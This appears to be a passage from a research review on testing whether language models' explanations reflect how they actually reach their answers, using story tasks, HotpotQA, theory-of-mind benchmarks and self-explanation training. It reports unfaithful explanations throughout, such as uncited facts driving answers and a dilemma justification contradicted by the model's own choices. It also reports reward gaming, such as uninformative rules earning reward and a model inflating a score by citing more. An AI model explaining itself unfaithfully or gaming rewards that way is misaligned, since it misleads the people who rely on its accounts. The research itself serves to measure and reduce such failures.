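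A reasoning trace that people rate as clear doesn't necessarily help them make better decisions. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues studied 559 people solving logical reasoning problems with a model's help. Those who saw a summary of the model's reasoning performed about as well as those who saw only its answer.

### Stories about what people believe

Stories about beliefs are harder to explain than stories about locations. In the classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To work out where Sally will look, the reader has to keep track of what she saw. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Harder questions involve nested beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is.

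Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models on theory of mind stories by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the correct answer and the correct format, but not the content of the reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 40.7% to 79.2% on one benchmark, while its responses became 88.4% shorter. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer where their reasoning should have been, which Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse".

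The best of the larger models, with 7 billion parameters, usually kept track of who had seen what. Lu and colleagues removed the final sentence of its reasoning, which gave the conclusion, and showed the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini. This still improved GPT-4o-mini's answers. However, supervised training on answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, and often better, so these benchmarks may not require written reasoning.

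*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that shortcuts can give up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks. Shortcuts worked especially well on questions that only require keeping track of a state, including many about beliefs. On four datasets without such shortcuts, models trained by reinforcement learning with written reasoning scored 7% higher on average than models trained the same way without it. An explanation may therefore be more likely to affect the answer when the task has no shortcuts.

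*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) asked for a short rule before each answer. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker secretly replaces the oat milk with almond milk. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. The reward was +2 points for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one, and +0.5 for a valid format, which only required the rule to contain the word "if" followed by some text.

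Average accuracy was 74.2% with rules and 67.0% with free-form reasoning. But when GPT-4o-mini received the rules with the story, those from larger models usually raised its accuracy, while those from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer lowered it, even though the small models' own answers had mostly improved. This is an indirect test of quality, since a rule like the one about Noor also gives away the answer. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could earn a high reward with an uninformative rule, because the reward doesn't check whether the rule is correct.

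A story simulator could close this gap for simple cases. It already tracks who was in the room when the marble moved, so it could compute what each person believes and compare those beliefs with the rule.

### Novels

People who have read a published novel have to judge a model's reasons for its answers about the book, because no simulator can provide the correct explanation. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced the NoCha benchmark, which tests whether models can tell true claims about novels from false ones. The paper includes examples of claims that models labelled correctly but justified wrongly, with explanations from researchers who had read the books. A model can easily get a true-or-false label right for a bad reason, because guessing is right half the time. Scoring the claims in pairs, with credit only if both labels are right, reduces the success rate of guessing to a quarter,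 but it doesn't check the justification.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) asked models to detect plot holes added to stories. The models often reported plot holes in unaltered stories too. A model that reports plot holes too readily will correctly flag many of the altered stories but may point to the wrong passage, so the passage it cites should be scored separately. The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

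### Do answers and explanations improve together?

Rosenbaum and colleagues concluded from e-QRAQ that better explanations go with better predictions. The results on word problems partly support this. As the number of operations rose from 15 to 23, answer accuracy fell from 98.8% to 58.0% and the share of valid traces fell from 98.8% to 42.4%. Among the 23-operation problems, the answer was right for 94% of those with a valid trace but only 32% of those with an invalid one.

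Answer accuracy and trace validity still need to be measured separately. The same group contains 750 right answers with invalid traces, which can't be seen from either average. On the bAbI stories, models with 94% answer accuracy cited the right facts only a quarter of the time. In one of the maze experiments, reinforcement learning improved the answers but made the traces worse.

The form of the explanation probably also matters. The e-QRAQ network only had to output a set of possible rooms or variables, while a trace fails if any of its steps is wrong. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being right, a two-step trace is valid 96% of the time and a 23-step trace only 63% of the time. A better test of Rosenbaum and colleagues' conclusion would be to train an agent on stories that need one query, test it on stories that need three, and count how often the answer and explanation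 are both right for each number of queries.

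## Testing whether the explanation reflects how the answer was reached

An agent can give a right answer and a right explanation without having used the explanation. Consider this story:

1. John picks up the football.
2. Mary picks up the milk.
3. John walks to the playground.
4. Mary walks to the kitchen.

An agent that has mixed up the football and the milk answers "kitchen" when asked where the football is, and cites sentences 2 and 4. The answer is wrong and the explanation has an $F_1$ of 0, but the explanation shows that the agent went wrong by tracking the milk instead of the football.

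A second agent answers "playground" only because that word often occurs near "football" in its training data, but it cites sentences 1 and 3 and earns full marks.

Changing the story can test whether an explanation reflects how the agent reached its answer, which the scores don't measure. If sentence 3 has John walk to the cellar, the second agent still answers "playground". If sentence 4 has Mary walk to the garden, the first agent's answer changes to "garden", as its explanation implies.

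Lamm and colleagues define faithfulness in this causal way. An explanation is faithful if changing it changes the answer; otherwise, it is only a rationale. Their own model predicts the answer and the explanation independently of each other, so by their definition it produces rationales. They leave open how to measure faithfulness.

Their user study shows why helpfulness can't replace such a measurement. They asked 354 people to judge answers, half of which were wrong. The participants' $F_1$ score for identifying the wrong answers was 57.6% without explanations and 62.5% with them. The explanations helped a little even though they had no connection to how the real model had reached its answers, because the researchers had written them by hand to imitate a hypothetical model.

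### Removing the cited facts

Schuff and colleagues examined the outputs of two HotpotQA models and found that some answers relied on facts the model didn't cite ("silent facts"), and some explanations cited facts that had nothing to do with the model's answer ("unused facts"). The better of the two models, from 2019, has separate outputs for the answer and the facts. It is trained on the sum of their losses, which doesn't reward it for citing the facts it used.

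Schuff and colleagues' two scores need no reference answers or explanations. For the fact-removal score, they delete up to $k$ of the facts that the model cited and record the share of answers that change, $c_{\text{rel}}$. They then restore the text, delete up to $k$ facts that the model didn't cite, and record the share that change this time, $c_{\text{irr}}$. The answer-location score uses the total number of answers $A$, the number $I$ that the model took from a cited fact and the number $O$ that it took from an uncited one:

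$$\text{fact removal} = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)}, \qquad \text{answer location} = \frac{I}{A + O}$$

With $k = 4$, deleting cited facts changed 77.06% of the 2019 model's answers and deleting uncited facts changed 16.39%. Its fact-removal score is therefore 0.7706 / 1.1639 = 0.662. It took 67.48% of its answers from cited facts and 11.55% from uncited ones, so its answer-location score is 0.6748 / 1.1155 = 0.605. The remaining answers, such as those taken from article titles, count in $A$ but in neither $I$ nor $O$.

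These are the results on HotpotQA's development set (in %), including three new models that Schuff and colleagues built from the 2019 one:

| Model | Changed without cited facts | Changed without other facts | Fact removal | Answer location | Answer $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HotpotQA model (2018) | 62.5 | 24.8 | 50.1 | 44.8 | 57.3 |
| 2019 model | 77.1 | 16.4 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
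| Selects facts first | 86.1 | 13.9 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 60.0 |
| Extra penalty in the loss | 81.7 | 11.4 | 73.3 | 67.9 | 63.6 |
| Both changes | 84.6 | 10.4 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 60.6 |

Designers should publish both shares as well as the fact-removal score, because agents with very different shares can get similar scores. For example, an agent whose answer changed whenever anything was missing would have worthless explanations, but it would score 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, almost the same as the original HotpotQA model.

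The task also biases the score. These models copy most answers from the text, so deleting the sentence that contains the answer usually forces the model to change its answer. This shows that the model took the answer from that sentence, but not that it used the other cited facts to find it.

### Answering only from the selected facts

The model that selects facts first is designed to give faithful explanations. It predicts which facts are relevant, replaces its internal representations of all the others with zeros, and answers from what is left. The share of answers taken from uncited facts fell from 11.6% to 1.5%.

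The separation isn't complete, because the model's layers process the whole text before it discards anything, so the representation of a selected sentence can contain information from a discarded one. This may be why deleting uncited facts still changed 13.9% of the answers, although the deletions may also have changed which facts the model selected. Passing only the text of the selected sentences to a separate model, as Barati and colleagues did, prevents this leakage.

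The design lowered the answer $F_1$ from 63.8% to 60.0%, partly because a mistake in selection is harder to recover from. The model's answers matched exactly 50.4% of the time when it selected all the labelled facts and 20.6% of the time when it selected none. The 2019 model's figures were 51.5% and 25.8%. Both models selected none of the labelled facts on only about 2% of questions.

The other change keeps the architecture and adds a penalty to the loss. If $p_a$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and $p_e$ its probability for the labelled facts, the penalty is

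$$p_a(1-p_e)\,c_1 + (1-p_a)\,p_e\,c_2 + (1-p_a)(1-p_e)\,c_3$$

The best values were 4.96, 2.02 and 3.10, so a right answer with a wrong explanation gets the largest penalty. Answer $F_1$ barely changed, but the precision of the cited facts fell from 78.0% to 66.8% while their recall rose from 85.3% to 93.3%. The model had learned to cite more, which alone raises the answer-location score, because an agent that cites the whole text always includes the sentence with the answer. Both scores should therefore be reported with the length of the explanations.

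Schuff and colleagues then showed 40 people 25 questions each, with answers and explanations from the 2019 model, a model with one of the two changes, or the human labels. Compared with the 2019 model, selecting facts first raised the share of answers that people judged correctly by 9.2%, and the penalty raised it by 10.8%. People also accepted wrong answers less often. The higher a model ranked on both new scores, the less often people accepted its wrong answers, while they accepted wrong answers most often from the model with the highest answer $F_1$. These rankings could match by chance, because any given order of three models has a one in six chance of arising at random and the researchers compared many pairs of measures.

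### When removal misleads

Deleting facts can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. HotpotQA's training questions always come with the paragraphs needed to answer them. If sentences are deleted from those paragraphs, a model may change its answer because the text is unfamiliar, not because it had used the deleted sentences.

Deletion can also miss facts that the agent used. In tExplain's apple story, Daniel picks up the apple in the bedroom and later puts it down there. If the agent relied on the sentence about putting it down, deleting that sentence may leave the answer unchanged, because the rest of the story still places the apple in the bedroom.

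Editing a sentence with a simulator is a better test than deleting it. The simulator can change where John walks in sentence 3, rerun the story and produce an ordinary text with a known new answer. It can also reject edits that break the story, such as one in which Bob leaves a patio he never entered. Each edit requires one more run of the agent. A changed answer still shows only that the agent depends on the sentence, not how it combines that sentence with the others.

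### Predicting the agent's next answer

In a different test, a reader sees the explanation and predicts how the agent will answer a related question. If the explanation describes how the agent decides, the reader should predict better with it than without it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, applied this test to SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes some questions that can't be answered from the passage. They formed 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. A model answered the first question and explained its answer, and GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

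| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Hong and Roth identified the influential sentences and words by altering the passage and measuring the effect on the model's output. The sentences helped much more than the explanation the model gave after answering, so a model's fluent explanation can be less informative than a sentence chosen this way.

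However, these gains don't measure faithfulness alone. The predictor's instructions contain the questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes the passage can help by supplying missing text. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned that the passage describes an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Without the reasoning, the predictor predicted that the model would date the Eastern office to 1890. With the reasoning, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, but it may have done so only because the reasoning supplied information about the passage.

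Two further checks suggest how large this effect is. A randomly chosen sentence raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by about 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence. Llama's step-by-step reasoning also improved predictions of the *other* models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for its own, so about three quarters of the benefit did not depend on which model had written the reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the predictor, the gain for Llama from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9 points, but the gain from the most influential sentence fell to 3.9.

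Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the problem of missing text by showing the predictor both cases in full. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The predictor must then anticipate the model's verdict on another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is

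$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

An increase from 70% to 80% gives 0.33, because the explanation removed a third of the errors.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. To test whether this reflects self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and the substitutes removed 31.7%. The models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in all five families. They do seem to contain some information about the models that others can't infer, but most of their predictive value comes from content that any capable model could write.

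An average can also hide badly misleading explanations. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Some of the errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this as a general objection to testing faithfulness on a single run. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would score 77.8% on their scale. The explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the gap between their score and a perfect one.

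Prediction tests work poorly on easy story tasks. If an agent answers 94% of the questions correctly, a predictor that solves each story itself will predict the agent's answer correctly 94% of the time, whatever the explanation. A designer would have to select stories on which the agent makes mistakes. On those stories, an explanation such as "I answer with the last room mentioned" would be very useful, while a correct explanation of where Mary went would make the predictor mispredict the agent's answer.

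The agent can also make the prediction itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit an input as little as possible so that their own prediction would change, then checked whether it did (*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*). Larger models succeeded substantially more often. This check needs only one more run and no separate predictor. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used similar checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Success can also be uninformative, because an edit such as sending John to the cellar would change the answer of almost any competent agent. An agent that proposes it may know how stories work without knowing how it reached its own answer.

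### Training on facts about the model

Experiments on a model can also supply training targets, in which case the ground truth is facts about the model rather than the story. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used three kinds of target. The first describes which inputs, such as city names, activate a particular direction in the model's internal representations.

The second comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of the model into another. For example, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its internal values with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the completion changes, perhaps to "Italy". The explainer, another copy of the model, learns to predict the result.

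The third kind is closest to a story task. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and ran the model with and without the hint. The explainer then had to state whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

The table shows how often each explainer's full prediction about Qwen3-8B was right (in %):

| Explainer | Patching | Removing the hint |
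|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Before training, the model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the true figure was about half. Simply asking a model whether a hint influenced it is therefore a poor test. After training, the model predicted its own behaviour much better than a different model with the same kind of training predicted it. Similarly, a trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B described that model's internal features better than the much larger 70-billion-parameter version did, even though that version was also trained for the task.

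Collecting these labels takes at least two runs of the model per example, and patching also requires access to the model's internal values. But the explainer needs relatively few labels. Trained on 0.8% of the available features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on feature descriptions. Once trained, it can give a new explanation without another experiment.

The experiments describe the model before training, but training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, so it may learn to give an accurate account of an earlier version of itself. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a loss that rewards correct explanations of the original model while keeping the current model's answers close to the original ones. Some answers changed anyway. Where the original labels disagreed with the model's current behaviour, its explanations matched the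 current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though it was never trained on labels based on that behaviour.

Without the part of the loss that kept the answers stable, the effect reversed, and the explanations described the original model better. Guo and colleagues also patched the models' internal values. In the model with stable answers, patches that shifted the answer shifted the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the other model. This is some of the strongest evidence that training can make an answer and its explanation depend on the same computation.

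The labels had to be reasonably accurate. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of them, the effect appeared if at least about 70% matched the model's current behaviour, but collapsed at 60%. They also trained Qwen3-8B on labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. The explanations still matched Qwen's behaviour best, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Each model in the study learned one narrow task, and the possible influence was always a known part of the input.

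### Rewarding a model for naming what influenced it

A model that can predict its own behaviour may still fail to mention the relevant influence in an ordinary explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short story. Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan did it to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is added to the story, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention that word.

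Each explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The reward applied only to the explanation. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so always mentioning the word would earn an average of 0.5, as would never mentioning it.

The main measure was the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For single inserted words, this correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If mistakes were equally common in both directions, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the explanation correctly included or omitted the word about 77% of the time. Supervised training to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a word had mattered also worked, but models trained this way still failed to mention the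 word in their explanations. For hints about what a user or teacher believes, the reported correlations after reinforcement learning are 0.664 and 0.607, identical to those for the supervised yes-or-no task, so one pair may be a reporting error.

Part of the improvement may not come from better explanations. Cheah and colleagues labelled insertions as influential or not by testing the original model, and didn't repeat these tests during training. The trained model's answers may have shifted towards the old labels, which would also raise the correlation. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. Training on one kind of insertion transferred weakly, if at all, to the other kind. The program looked for forms of the inserted word, so it could miss an explanation that referred to Jordan's secrecy as "hiding the work".

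Even explainers trained on experimental results are often wrong. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trained models to explain the scores of reward models, which rate responses during the training of language models. It counted an explanation as verified only if adding the behaviour it named to one response raised the score and removing that behaviour from another lowered it. For one explainer, training on the results of such tests raised the share of verified explanations from 32.3% to 48.4%.

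The same approach would suit a story agent, because a simulator can produce as many coherent edits as needed. The designer would run the agent on the original story and on a version with one changed sentence, then reward it for correctly stating whether that sentence affects its answer. The agent that confused the football with the milk would receive the full explanation reward for naming sentence 4, but no reward for its answer. The designer would need to repeat the runs as the agent learned, and the reward would cover only the kinds of edit the simulator makes.
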